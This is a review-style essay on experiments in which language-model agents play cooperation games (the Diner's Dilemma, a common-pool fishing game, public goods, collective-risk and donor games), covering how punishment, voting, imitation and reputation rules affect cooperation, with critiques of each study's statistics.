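That comparison doesn't include the benefit of cooperation, which explains the words "or anything else" in the title. Moralists could equally well enforce a rule that everyone must destroy 15 tokens a round. Each member would obey to avoid a larger penalty, even though all would be better off without the rule.

The argument explains how a norm lasts once moralists are common, but a lone moralist among reluctant cooperators bears at least as high a cost as any other lone punisher. Later models offer ways around this. Boyd, Gintis and colleagues (2003) point out in *The evolution of altruistic punishment* that punishers do worse than other cooperators only when there is someone to punish, so their disadvantage shrinks towards zero as free-riders become rare. Scientific American's *Punishing Cheaters Promotes the Evolution of Cooperation* describes a 2010 model in which members punish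 together once enough of them are willing, and each one's cost falls as more join.

### Agents who split a restaurant bill

In *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies*, Warnakulasuriya, Dissanayake and colleagues (2025) gave Boyd and Richerson's four strategies to language-model agents. Eight agents running on Llama-3-70B (2024) lived in a simulated town and ate out in two groups of four. Each group played the Diner's Dilemma, in which each member orders either a budget meal or a premium one and the group splits the bill equally. An agent that orders the premium meal pays only a quarter of the extra cost, and its three companions pay the rest.

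Each agent's prompt contains one of the four strategies in plain English, along with a lifestyle, such as a taste for morning runs. After the meal, agents decide whether to scold anyone who ordered the premium option. In a second round, moralists can punish those who failed to scold. Each punishment reduces the punisher's payoff by k and the target's by p.

Strategies then spread by payoff-biased imitation. The program compares each agent A with a randomly chosen agent B from either group, and A adopts B's strategy with probability

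1 / (1 + e^−(B's payoff − A's payoff))

A switches half the time even when the two are level, 73% of the time when B is ahead by 1 unit, and 95% of the time when B is ahead by 3.

Warnakulasuriya and colleagues tested two starting populations, each with three rules about the price of punishment. They ran each combination once, for ten dinners.

| Price of punishment | Start with 3 moralists, 2 punishers, 1 easygoing, 2 reluctant | Start with 2 moralists, 2 punishers, 1 easygoing, 3 reluctant |
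|---|---|---|
| Left to the model | Reluctant cooperators took over by the second dinner | Reluctant cooperators took over |
| Costs 1, removes 3 | Moralists and punishers remained | Only moralists remained |
| Costs 1, removes 6 | Only moralists remained | Moralists and punishers remained |

Reluctant cooperators took over in both runs that did not state values for punishment and died out in all four that did. If stating the values made no difference, two takeovers among six runs would both fall in those two runs one time in 15, so the pattern is suggestive but not conclusive. Warnakulasuriya and colleagues infer that, without stated values, the model chose penalties too small to offset the gain from a premium meal. If so, the result reflects how Llama values a scolding when it isn't told the size of the penalty. The experiment had no version without punishment.

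The results don't show that a penalty of 6 works better than a penalty of 3. Moralists took over completely once at each penalty. When nobody is left to punish, moralists and cooperator-punishers earn the same, so agents switch between the two at random, and in a population of eight either can disappear by chance.

The larger penalty may have helped moralists in one run. In the population with three moralists, one group began with one agent of each strategy. A moralist that follows its instructions in that group punishes the reluctant cooperator, the easygoing cooperator, and the cooperator-punisher, which failed to punish the easygoing cooperator. At the first dinner, the moralist loses 3 units by punishing them, whatever the size of the penalty. The cooperator-punisher loses 1 unit by punishing and another 3 or 6 by being punished, so the larger penalty increases the moralist's advantage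 over it from 1 unit to 4. In the other population, the easygoing cooperator and the punishers started in different groups, so no punisher had failed to punish it at the outset. With only one run of each version, this explanation is hard to distinguish from chance.

### Did these agents discover a norm?

Warnakulasuriya and colleagues gave every agent a starting instruction about when to cooperate and whom to punish, so the agents did not have to invent the norm whose emergence the paper describes. Each agent's orders matched its instruction 100% of the time, and a formula determined which agents changed strategy. Agents could not write new strategies or revise their own, whereas newcomers in Vallinder and Hughes's donor game wrote theirs.

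A short program with four fixed rules would probably have produced much the same results as the language-model agents once the payoffs were set. Comparing the two would show whether the model contributed anything beyond following instructions. The experiment does show that Llama-3-70B could follow these strategies reliably despite irrelevant details, since the agents' lifestyles did not affect their choices. Achieving this reliability took work, because long and complicated prompts had led to inconsistent answers during development.

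The charts also show the agents' strategies, not their behaviour. A reluctant cooperator orders the budget meal, which counts as cooperating, once another agent has punished it, so some agents could be cooperating even if the whole population were reluctant cooperators.

Cooperation did not require imitation in this design. Every starting group included a moralist, who should have scolded each reluctant cooperator at the first dinner. If all eight agents had then kept their strategies, everyone would have ordered the budget meal from the second dinner on, whatever the price of punishment. Imitation made collapse possible by turning punishers into reluctant cooperators that nobody had yet punished. Large enough penalties prevented this by lowering the reluctant cooperators' payoffs, so few agents copied them.

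### Fishing, punishing and voting

Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, gave agents more freedom to form their own rules. In their common-pool game, which they presented at AAMAS 2026, villagers fish from a shared lake. Each round has four steps:

1. Each agent chooses a fishing effort between 0 and 1. Its catch is proportional to its effort and to the number of fish in the lake.
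2. Each agent may name one villager to punish. The target loses a fixed amount, and the prompt states what the punisher must pay.
3. Each agent sees the others' efforts and total payoffs, and updates its personal strategy.
4. Each agent proposes a policy for the community. The agents vote, and the winning text appears in everyone's prompt in the next round.

Every villager also eats a fixed amount of fish per round and starves if its payoff falls below zero. The prompts contain this warning but no formula for payoffs or the fish's reproduction rate, so agents must learn from experience how much fishing the lake can sustain. Gupta and colleagues wanted to avoid a familiar game with a visible payoff table, because a model might recall the cooperative solution from its training data.

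In the third step, agents can imitate high earners but don't have to. The program shows each language-model agent how others have fared, and the model's output determines how the agent responds. Gupta and colleagues used a copying formula only in a companion simulation with simple programmed agents, and it was nearly the same as the one used by Warnakulasuriya and colleagues.

If R fish remain after a round of fishing, the stock grows by

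r × R × (1 − R/300)

before the next round. The growth rate r is 0.6 in the rich environment and 0.2 in the harsh one, and growth is fastest when 150 fish remain. The lake can therefore yield at most 45 fish a round in the rich environment and 15 in the harsh one. Split among ten villagers, the number given in the list of parameters, that is 4.5 or 1.5 fish each. The list omits how much each villager must eat. If the figure is above 1.5, even perfectly restrained villagers would eventually starve in the harsh environment.

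Gupta and colleagues tested each environment with altruistic or selfish starting strategies, and added groups with half of each. An altruistic agent might start with "Preserve the lake for future generations" and a selfish one with "Take as much as you can before others do". These sentences are like the assigned strategies in the Diner's Dilemma, except that agents can rewrite them after every round.

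### Which groups survived?

The study tested seven models from 2024 and 2025, with ten runs for each combination of model, environment and starting condition. Each run lasted up to 50 rounds, ending early if the stock collapsed or a villager starved.

In the rich environment, groups running on the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 often reached the limit and lasted significantly longer than those on any other model. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o groups typically lasted about 30 rounds. Gupta and colleagues' statistical comparison placed these two in the same band as Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-32B, and GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.3-70B in another, apparently the shortest-lived. Llama-3.3-70B agents managed the lake poorly even though they had been the most generous contributors of tokens in SanctSim.

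The choice of model accounted for 28% of the variation in survival in the rich environment, and the starting strategies for only 2%. Differences between models were smaller in the harsh environment. Altruistic groups survived longer when they ran on DeepSeek-R1, Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-4o, while groups on the other models overfished and collapsed early whatever their starting strategies.

Survival is an imperfect measure of cooperation because a group can starve by fishing too little. In the rich environment, altruistic groups running on the smaller models sometimes starved even though the lake had enough fish to feed them, and selfish groups often outlived them. Gupta and colleagues therefore also divide each round's total catch by the largest sustainable catch, so a ratio above 1 means overfishing. After an early period of overfishing, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o groups settled at lower ratios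 than DeepSeek-R1 groups and stayed there.

The agents' proposed policies are consistent with this difference. In the published examples from the rich environment, both DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o agents begin by recommending maximum effort. By round 10, the DeepSeek-R1 policy recommends an effort of 0.6, with exceptions for struggling villagers. GPT-4o's recommendation falls to 0.9, then 0.8, and reaches 0.6 only in round 30. Gupta and colleagues describe GPT-4o's targets as essentially unchanged, but this is true only after round 30. The later DeepSeek-R1 policies add a common fund for poorer villagers and, in round 50, penalties. These are single examples, but they suggest that DeepSeek-R1 groups lasted longer partly because they found a workable level of fishing sooner and then helped villagers who could not get by on it.

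### How closely did the agents agree?

To measure agreement, Gupta and colleagues turned each agent's final norm into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Individual similarity is the average similarity between pairs of agents' norms. Alignment is the average similarity between each agent's norm and the group's average norm. Claude Sonnet 4 agents scored very high on both, and the two Llama models scored low.

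These are effectively one measure. Since all the vectors have the same length, for a group of N agents

alignment = √((1 + (N − 1) × similarity) / N)

so ten agents with a similarity of 0.5 always have an alignment of 0.74. A high score on both adds nothing to a high score on one. The group norm in this calculation is also an average of the agents' own norms, not the policy that won the vote, so neither figure shows whether agents accepted the policy.

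Agreement did not guarantee survival either, since agents can all agree on a rule that lets the fish run out or leaves someone to starve. Groups of GPT-4o-mini agents agreed more closely than groups of GPT-4o agents but did worse in the rich environment.

### What happened without the vote or the view of peers?

To find out which parts of the design mattered, Gupta and colleagues removed the vote, the chance to learn from peers, or both. They tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B in both environments and from all three starts. The table shows the average number of rounds groups survived. The figure for the complete design is calculated from the other three and an overall average of 20.98, which seems to cover all 720 runs, judging by the sample sizes in the statistical tests.

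| | Agents could learn from peers | Agents could not |
|---|---|---|
| Agents voted on a policy | about 23.0 | 27.1 |
| No vote | 17.6 | 16.2 |

Voting extended average survival by about 11 rounds when agents could not learn from their peers and by more than 5 when they could. Learning from peers extended survival by only about 1 round in groups without a vote and shortened it by about 4 rounds in groups with one. Gupta and colleagues call social learning the main evolutionary driver in their framework, but in these averages voting increased survival far more.

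Their tests imply a spread of about 20 rounds, so the benefit of voting is unlikely to be due to chance. The apparent harm from learning is less certain, because a gap of 4 rounds would appear about 6% of the time if learning made no difference.

Gupta and colleagues suggest that when agents can observe their peers, they imitate whoever is doing best in the short term. On a shared lake, the villager who fishes the most earns the most in a given round, while the damage to the fish stock appears later and affects everyone. Imitators therefore see the reward for overfishing before the harm. A shared policy can counter this by setting the same limit for all agents at once.

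The benefit of voting also varied by model. Among groups that voted but could not learn from peers, those using GPT-4o lasted only 16.65 rounds, while those using the other two models averaged 32.33. Groups that started out selfish lasted 38.21 rounds, compared with about 21.5 for the rest. Perhaps selfish agents caught enough to avoid early starvation, and voting then restrained them before the stock collapsed.

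Removing the view of peers may also have affected punishment, because agents choose whom to punish by looking at others' efforts and payoffs. Gupta and colleagues describe agents with neither the vote nor social learning as relying only on their own history and feedback from the environment. Such agents could still punish but would have little basis for choosing a target. If the same was true of the groups that voted without seeing their peers, the difference between the two columns reflects the loss of well-targeted punishment as well as imitation.

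### Did punishment do any of the work?

Gupta and colleagues switched punishment off, in round 15, only in the simulation with simple programmed agents. Cooperation then declined and the stock ran down faster than in simulations where punishment continued. But their list of parameters sets the cost of punishing at zero, so these agents had nothing to gain by leaving punishment to others, and the problem that Boyd and Richerson's moralists are meant to solve did not arise.

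The language-model agents' prompt has a field for the punisher's cost, but the only value listed is zero. If that value applied to these agents too, punishing cost them nothing. Gupta and colleagues don't report how often these agents punished or whom they punished. Their paper presents punishment and social learning as mechanisms that can produce cooperation across different models, but its language-model results show no separate effect of punishment.

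In the Diner's Dilemma, which involved no vote, punishment probably affected the outcome, because reluctant cooperators disappeared from both populations when its cost was stated. The copying formula was the same in every run, so we can't tell from those results what imitation added, though judging by the logic of the strategies, it was probably mainly a threat to cooperation.

Neither experiment therefore measures punishment and imitation separately in the same group of language-model agents. Gupta and colleagues' design could do so by turning punishment on and off in each of its four versions, which would make eight versions and 1,440 runs with the same three models. Punishing would have to reduce the punisher's own payoff, and agents would need to see who had fished too much even in the versions without imitation. Showing them each other's efforts but not payoffs would let them identify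 offenders without learning which strategy had earned the most. As of October 2026, no one appears to have published such a test, or a repeat of either experiment with newer models.

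## Which models and strategies spread when users copy whatever earns most?

In large groups, assistants told to be selfish take over, and contributions almost stop. Cooperation does much better in pairs and in groups of four. Which model spreads depends on the game, the size of the group and the other models available.

The evidence comes from simulations without costly punishment or reputations. In the largest simulation, users choose a model and an attitude for it, see what others have earned, and copy the choices of those who did better. In the donor game, players instead passed on written strategies.

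### Strategies written in advance

In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao, Leibo and Du asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini to describe complete strategies for a repeated game, then had each description turned into a short program. Each program makes all of a player's choices in the game, so a simulation with hundreds of players needs no further calls to the model.

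Each request specified a collective or a selfish attitude, using one of four words for each, such as "altruistic" for collective or "opportunistic" for selfish. Willis, Zhao and colleagues collected 512 strategies for every combination of model, attitude and game, or 9,216 in all. The results do not show how a model would play if its user did not specify an attitude.

In each round, a player either cooperates or defects, then learns how many of the others cooperated but not which ones. There are three games:

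- In the public goods game, a defector keeps 1 unit and a cooperator contributes it. The multiplier is 2.
- In the collective-risk game, everyone receives 2 units if at least half the group cooperates. Defectors get 1 unit more whether or not the group succeeds.
- In the common-pool game, defectors harvest twice as much of a shared stock as cooperators. If everyone cooperates, each player takes 2 units a round and the stock recovers fully. If everyone defects, each takes 4 units in the first round and nothing is left.

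The paper prints the most typical program from each set for the public goods game. Claude's selfish program defects in the first two rounds and the last. In between, it cooperates only some of the time, and only if at least two others have just cooperated. Four copies of it would never cooperate, because none would go first. Gemini's selfish strategies were more likely than the other models' to cooperate in the first round, which seems to be why groups of them did best.

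### How a choice of assistant spreads

The population has 512 users, whom the simulation sorts into groups of 4 or 64. After the games, a user may switch to another user's model and attitude. The simulation uses the copying formula from the Diner's Dilemma, with an added setting, b, for the strength of selection:

1 / (1 + e^(−b × gap))

The gap is how much more the other user earned, scaled so that the largest possible gap is 1. With b = 1, a gap of 0.1 gives a 52.5% chance of copying, and a gap of 1 gives 73.1%. With b = 4, the same gaps give 59.9% and 98.2%.

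Copying with b = 1 is close to a coin toss, but small advantages add up over the simulation's 2,000 generations. If every user made one comparison per generation and one choice always earned 0.1 more than its only alternative, that choice would grow from half of the population to 99% in about 90 generations.

### Small groups and large groups

Willis, Zhao and colleagues measure welfare on a scale from the lowest total a group could earn (0%) to the highest (100%). In the main public goods simulations, with b = 1 and 100 runs, welfare was 65% in groups of 4 and 4% in groups of 64.

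The next table shows the results for all three games at three strengths of selection. The figures for b = 1 come from a version in which users played 16 games per generation instead of 4, which made little difference.

| Game and group size | Welfare, b = 0.25 | Welfare, b = 1 | Welfare, b = 4 | Selfish users, b = 0.25 | Selfish users, b = 1 | Selfish users, b = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods, 4 | 71% | 63% | 49% | 47% | 60% | 82% |
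| Collective risk, 4 | 67% | 57% | 56% | 74% | 81% | 76% |
| Common pool, 4 | 83% | 90% | 94% | 39% | 46% | 88% |
| Public goods, 64 | 19% | 4% | 1% | 77% | 90% | 96% |
| Collective risk, 64 | 26% | 23% | 24% | 76% | 91% | 97% |
| Common pool, 64 | 24% | 14% | 8% | 64% | 80% | 94% |

The welfare figures are not comparable across games. In the public goods game, welfare equals the share of choices that were contributions, because each contribution adds 1 unit to the group's total. In the collective-risk game, a group of 64 in which nobody contributes still scores about 24%, because the worst outcome is falling one contributor short of the target. The 23% in the table therefore means that large groups almost never reached the target.

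The selfish label also poorly predicts what an assistant does. With b = 1, 60% of users in the small public goods groups were selfish, yet 63% of choices were contributions. Selfish users must therefore have contributed at least 38% of the time, even if collective users always contributed. In groups of 64, collective users made up 10% of the population but only 4% of choices were contributions, so collective users must have mostly stopped contributing.

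In the most extreme case, the common-pool game in groups of four, the share of selfish strategies doubled and welfare rose as selection became stronger. Gemini's selfish strategies took over 87% of the population, and they managed the stock well when they played one another.

The winning model changed with the game and the group size. These shares, again for b = 1 with 16 games per generation, combine both attitudes and may not add up to 100% because of rounding:

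| Game and group size | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | GPT-5.4 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods, 4 | 38% | 45% | 16% |
| Collective risk, 4 | 45% | 15% | 40% |
| Common pool, 4 | 8% | 84% | 8% |
| Public goods, 64 | 7% | 20% | 73% |
| Collective risk, 64 | 7% | 8% | 86% |
| Common pool, 64 | 45% | 17% | 38% |

The ranking of models is sensitive to the experimental setup. The paper's first version, from February 2026, compared six models under a different copying rule. In that version, Claude Haiku 4.5's selfish strategies won all 100 public goods runs at both group sizes. In the later version, they lost to GPT-5.4 Mini's strategies in large groups. The prompts, the competing models and the copying rule all differed between versions, so it is unclear which change mattered. Welfare was poor in groups of 64 in both versions.

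The first version also shows that the best model for the group does not necessarily spread. Groups running on DeepSeek R1 did well in the public goods game even when every user had asked for exploitative behaviour, but DeepSeek R1 won only 1 of 600 runs in the evolutionary simulations.

### Why did small groups do better?

Willis, Zhao and colleagues suggest group selection as an explanation. By chance, some small groups consist entirely of collective users. These groups earn far more than others, so their members attract imitators. If half the population is collective, about one in 16 groups of four will be entirely collective, but a group of 64 almost never will be.

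Chance grouping cannot be the whole explanation, at least in the public goods game. In a group of four, a user who contributes one unit ends up 0.5 units worse off after receiving a share of the pot. If some users always contribute and the rest never do, random grouping gives both types the same groupmates on average. Free-riders therefore earn 0.5 units more on average and spread, however well groups made up entirely of contributors do.

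Contributors can come out ahead only if their contributions change what others do. Two of the printed programs show how this can happen. GPT's typical collective program starts by cooperating and keeps cooperating as long as at least half the group does. Gemini's typical selfish program starts by defecting, but once half the group cooperates, it is likely to start cooperating and continue until the last round.

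In a group of four where one user runs the GPT program and two run the Gemini program, the fourth user earns almost twice as much by making the collective choice, the GPT program. Half the group then cooperates from the start, the other two soon join, and everyone earns 2 units in most rounds. If the fourth user chooses the Gemini program, cooperation ends after one round and everyone then earns 1 unit per round.

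In larger groups, one user's choice is much less likely to decide the outcome. If one user in five runs the GPT program and the rest run Gemini's, a newcomer's choice decides the outcome in 38% of groups of four. In a group of 64, it does so only if exactly 31 of the other 63 users run the GPT program, which almost never happens.

The larger groups also had less incentive to contribute, because the multiplier stayed at 2. A contributor's own return on each unit fell from 0.5 in groups of 4 to 0.03 in groups of 64, so the net loss per unit almost doubled, from 0.5 to 0.97. The collapse in large groups therefore reflects both the greater number of players and the weaker incentive. A multiplier of 32 would restore the return of 0.5 in groups of 64, but it would also make full cooperation worth 32 units per player instead of 2. Running groups of 64 with both multipliers would at least show how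 much the incentive matters.

### When players meet in pairs

The same approach gives more encouraging results in two-player games. In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet write aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two cooperators earn 3 points each and two defectors earn 1 each. If only one player defects, the defector earns 5 and the cooperator earns 0.

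Selection follows a Moran process, a standard model from population genetics:

1. Each of 12 players has an attitude and plays 1,000 rounds against every other player. For each match, the simulation draws a random program from the 25 written for that attitude.
2. The simulation picks one player to copy, with a probability proportional to its total score.
3. The copy replaces a player chosen at random.
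4. The process repeats until all 12 players have the same attitude.

If attitude made no difference to scores, each attitude would win in proportion to its initial share. Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) repeated the experiment with four newer models and 500 runs per condition instead of 100. The table shows how often aggressive players took over under the simplest prompt. In the conditions with noise, each choice had a 10% chance of flipping to its opposite.

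| Model | 4 of 12 aggressive at start | The same, with noise | 8 of 12 aggressive at start | The same, with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| If attitude made no difference | 33% | 33% | 67% | 67% |
| GPT-4o | 14% | 16% | 66% | 59% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4% | 15% | 36% | 41% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2% | 24% | 12% | 60% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2% | 20% | 24% | 61% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 31% | 36% | 63% |
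| GPT-5.4 Mini | 2% | 14% | 22% | 52% |

Aggressive strategies did poorly even though some of them outscored their opponents. GPT-4o's aggressive strategies averaged 2.09 points a round against cooperative ones, which earned only 1.55 in those matches but 3.00 against one another. In a population with four players of each attitude, an aggressive player would average about 2.08 points and a cooperative one 2.47. With eight aggressive players, both would average 1.94, which explains why aggressive strategies then won almost exactly as often as expected from their initial share.

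Noise helped aggressive players in most cases. Willis, Du and colleagues suggest that noise conceals exploitation because an opponent can't be sure that a defection was deliberate.

With equal starting numbers and no noise, aggressive players won less than a third of the time in all 12 combinations of model and prompt. Zúñiga Bolívar emphasises that cooperative players won most often in 10 of the 12, but this is weaker evidence. Cooperative and neutral players' strategies behaved almost identically, so the division of wins between them means little.

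Zúñiga Bolívar also concludes that a model's provider predicts the outcome better than its generation does, but the evidence for this is weak. Under the simplest prompt, with equal starting numbers and no noise, the only significant differences were between Gemini 3.1 Pro and the other three models, one of which was also Google's. Describing the game as a real-world situation such as a trade negotiation raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's aggressive wins from 2% to 24%, a larger change than any gap between models under the simplest prompt. Each provider's model also wrote the code for its own strategies, so coding ability may account for part of the difference.

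Asking a model to criticise and rewrite its strategy helped aggressive players too. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, this raised aggressive strategies' share of wins from 2% to 23%, and their average score from 61% to 91% of the average for cooperative strategies.

GPT-5.4 Mini's results in pairs were very different from its results in the large groups. Its aggressive strategies almost never cooperated. In pairs, cooperative opponents responded by no longer cooperating, and each side earned only about 1.1 points a round. In a group of 64, players cannot withdraw cooperation from one free-rider without withdrawing it from everyone, and GPT-5.4 Mini's selfish strategies dominated two of the three games. This difference in how others can respond would explain why the two studies' conclusions seem to conflict, although the studies also used different games and prompts. Since every population in the prisoner's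 dilemma ran on a single model, those runs provide no evidence about which model users would adopt.

### Mixed groups under a shared risk

*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) puts different models in the same group and has them decide round by round. Six players start with 40 units each and can put 0, 2 or 4 units into a pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool reaches 120 units, players keep whatever they have left. If it falls short, a disaster wipes out everyone's remaining units with probability p.

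An equal share of the target is 20 units, or 2 per round, and leaves each player with 20. If nobody contributes, each player expects to keep (1 − p) × 40 units. That is 36 at a 10% risk and 4 at a 90% risk, so reaching the target raises the group's expected earnings only when the risk is above 50%. People seem to respond to the level of risk, since half of the human groups in the original experiment reached the target at a 90% risk and none did at 10%.

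Four of the five models contributed about the same amount at every risk above zero. Huynh and colleagues then told each agent, in a neutrally worded prompt, that only its own final payoff mattered.

| Model | No risk, original prompt | No risk, goal stated | 10% risk, goal stated | 90% risk, goal stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
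| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

Under the original prompt, four models contributed even when there was no risk, so their contributions protected nothing and only cost them units. Most of these contributions continued when the prompt used neutral wording and didn't state the goal. When the prompt did state the goal, only GPT-5.6 Luna changed from contributing little at low risk to contributing an equal share at high risk. Strong risk aversion could explain why Claude and Gemini agents paid 20 units to avoid a 10% risk, but not why agents paid when there was no risk.

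For some models, the problem does not seem to be a lack of knowledge. When Huynh and colleagues asked separately which plan paid more on average, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-5.6 Luna mostly gave the right answer for each level of risk, but their contributions hardly changed.

The models responded more to their partners than to risk. Huynh and colleagues placed one agent with five programmed players that always gave 0, 2 or 4. The partners' behaviour explained 69% to 92% of the variation in contributions for every model except Grok 4.20, and risk explained at most 5%. The models' responses still fell well short of the best available play. When partners gave nothing and the group could no longer reach the target, Qwen3-235B contributed another 12 units per game. The prompt did not show the running total, so arithmetic errors may explain some of this waste.

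Mixing models made groups less reliable. A typical Qwen3-235B agent contributed 2 units in each of the first nine rounds and nothing in the last. Groups of six Gemini agents reached the target every time, usually with no surplus, but groups of five Gemini agents and one Qwen agent reached it in only 11 of 30 games. One Grok agent, by contrast, contributed enough to cover the shortfall of five Qwen agents in most games. The other models, except Qwen, contributed less as the number of Grok agents rose. A model's success in groups of its own copies is therefore a poor guide to its success in mixed groups.

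### Whom do users compare themselves with?

Huynh and colleagues used the payoffs from these games to simulate which model would spread. In a population of six, which forms a single group, selection favoured Qwen3-235B. In a population of 30, which the simulation mixes at random into groups of six, selection favoured Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite when the risk was 50% or 90%, and Qwen when the risk was 10%.

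A simplified example shows why. Suppose one Qwen agent contributes 18 units and every Gemini agent contributes 20. The Qwen agent's group contributes 118 units in total and misses the target, while all-Gemini groups reach it. The table gives expected earnings.

| Risk of disaster | Qwen agent | Gemini agents in its group | Average Gemini agent in a population of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 19.8 | 18.0 | 19.7 |
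| 50% | 11.0 | 10.0 | 18.3 |
| 90% | 2.2 | 2.0 | 16.9 |

The Qwen agent always earns more than the others in its group because it gives less and faces the same risk. If group members compare themselves only with each other, the others will tend to copy it, even at a 90% risk, where giving 2 units too few lowers its own expected earnings by nearly 18. In the larger population, most Gemini agents belong to groups that succeeded, and at moderate or high risk they earn far more than the Qwen agent. At a 10% risk, missing the target reduces expected earnings so little that the Qwen agent still earns slightly more.

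The narrower comparison reduced success considerably. At a 90% risk, groups running on the models that selection favoured in a population of six reached the target 47% of the time, compared with 76% if each model was equally likely to be chosen. The winner in each case stayed the same when Huynh and colleagues resampled the games or strengthened selection, but not when they removed one of the candidate models or made selection weak.

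Larger groups reduced cooperation in one study, while a larger population increased it in another. These results are compatible because a larger population lets users compare different groups, whereas larger groups make those comparisons less informative. Random groups of 64 have nearly the same mix of users. If half the population is collective, the collective share typically varies by about 25 percentage points between groups of four but by only 6 between groups of 64.

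The studies agree on this much despite measuring different things:

| Study | What spreads | One step of selection | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willis, Du and colleagues; Zúñiga Bolívar | An attitude, within one model | A copy of one player replaces another | How often each attitude takes over |
| Willis, Zhao and colleagues | A model and an attitude | Users play several games, then may copy a higher earner | Welfare and each choice's share of users |
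| Huynh and colleagues | A model, with the same prompt for all | A newcomer's model takes over or disappears | Each model's long-run share and how often groups reach the target |

In all these cases, a player can earn more than its companions while lowering its own earnings, as GPT-4o's aggressive strategies and the Qwen agent both did. Such a player spreads if users compare earnings only among their companions, but tends to become less common if they can also see groups or pairs that cooperated. Huynh and colleagues cite a related June 2026 study, *Group Selection Promotes Prosocial Prompts in Populations of LLM Agents*, in which prompts collapsed into defection when individuals competed but stayed prosocial when selection acted on groups.

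Real users may have less information than these simulations assume. If hundreds of assistants share a rate-limited service, a user might notice that a neighbour's assistant gets more done, but would rarely see how the same service performs for a group whose assistants all limit their use. Willis, Zhao and colleagues leave out brand loyalty and the effort and expense of switching, which would slow the spread of any assistant, selfish or cooperative.

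## Can reputation, gossip or contracts do the work of paid punishment?

A player can also sanction a free-rider by refusing to help it, which saves resources instead of using them up. This deters free-riding only if other players learn who the free-riders are and do not hold the refusal against the player. Among language-model agents, gossip and contracts have raised cooperation substantially, while a bare record of past behaviour has helped much less. No published study appears to have compared any of these three with paid punishment in the same game.

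### When refusing help damages the refuser

Suppose that helping costs a donor 1 unit and gives the recipient 5. A donor that refuses keeps 1 unit and deprives the recipient of 5. At SanctSim's price, a punisher would pay about 1.7 tokens to take 5 from another player. But refusing is risky, because when the refuser later needs help, the next donor knows only that it once refused somebody, not why.

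The size of that risk depends on the rule onlookers use to judge donors. Four common rules differ only in how they rate donors who met a recipient not in good standing.

| Rule | Helps a good recipient | Refuses a good recipient | Helps a bad recipient | Refuses a bad recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | good | bad | good | bad |
| Simple standing | good | bad | good | good |
| Shunning | good | bad | bad | bad |
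| Stern judging | good | bad | bad | good |

In *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, Pires, Samson and colleagues (2025) write each rule as four digits in the order of these columns, with 1 for good. They give 1, 0, 0, 0 for both shunning and stern judging. The code for stern judging is a misprint for 1, 0, 0, 1, since they describe that rule as approving of refusing to help bad recipients.

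In one example, player B meets A, a free-rider with a bad reputation, and in the next round needs help from C, who helps only players in good standing. Under image scoring, refusing to help A leaves B 4 units worse off than helping, because B gives up 1 unit and later receives 5 if it helps, but ends with nothing if it refuses. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026) points out that image scoring cannot distinguish such a refusal from plain exploitation.

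Under simple standing, B keeps its good reputation either way, so it ends with 4 units if it helps and 5 if it refuses. The justified refusal now leaves B better off, but only by the unit it saved by not helping. The difference is much larger under stern judging, because B ends with 5 units if it refuses and loses 1 if it helps. Under shunning, B gets a bad reputation whatever it does because it met A, so bad reputations spread to players who have done nothing wrong.

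### Which rules do language models apply?

Pires and colleagues asked 21 models, the newest from early 2025, to judge whether a donor is good or bad. Each prompt describes the donor helping or refusing to help another person and gives the model's earlier opinion of that person. The team varied the names, situations and phrasing to make 43,200 prompts.

Apart from Llama 2 7B, the models generally approved of helping good recipients and disapproved of refusing them. Most also approved of helping bad recipients. They differed over refusing to help bad recipients, which placed most of them between image scoring and simple standing. Newer and larger versions within a family tended to come closer to simple standing.

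Pires and colleagues estimated how these verdicts would affect cooperation by simulating 100 people. Each person always helps, never helps, or helps only those in good standing, and tends to copy whoever earns more. The recipient of help gains five times what the helper gives up. Everyone adopts the language model's verdict on everyone else, with occasional errors.

| Rule | A model whose verdicts came close | Predicted share of encounters with help |
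|---|---|---|
| Stern judging | Llama 3.3 70B | 96% |
| Simple standing | GPT-4o | 75% |
| Image scoring | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 51% |
| Shunning | Llama 3.1 8B (mixed with image scoring) | 24% |

The percentages apply to the rules themselves, and a model can produce less cooperation than the rule it resembles. GPT-4o sometimes approved of donors who refused to help good recipients, which was enough to keep predicted cooperation low. No language model plays in this simulation, so the figures describe a society that takes all its moral opinions from one model and don't predict how agents running on that model would treat one another.

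The ranking also depends on everyone sharing the same opinions. When Pires and colleagues let people form private opinions, Llama 3.3 70B fell from the best result to almost no cooperation. Suppose B refuses to cooperate with A because B thinks A is bad, but an onlooker thinks A is good. Under stern judging, the onlooker condemns B while someone who shares B's view of A approves, so a disagreement about A leads to one about B. Image scoring avoids this because the verdict depends only on what B did. Accordingly, Claude 3.5 Haiku's verdicts sustained moderate cooperation whether opinions were shared or private.

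Telling a model that its goal was to maximise cooperation moved its verdicts towards image scoring. This shift would help when opinions are private, but when they are public, the simulation predicts less cooperation under image scoring than under simple standing.

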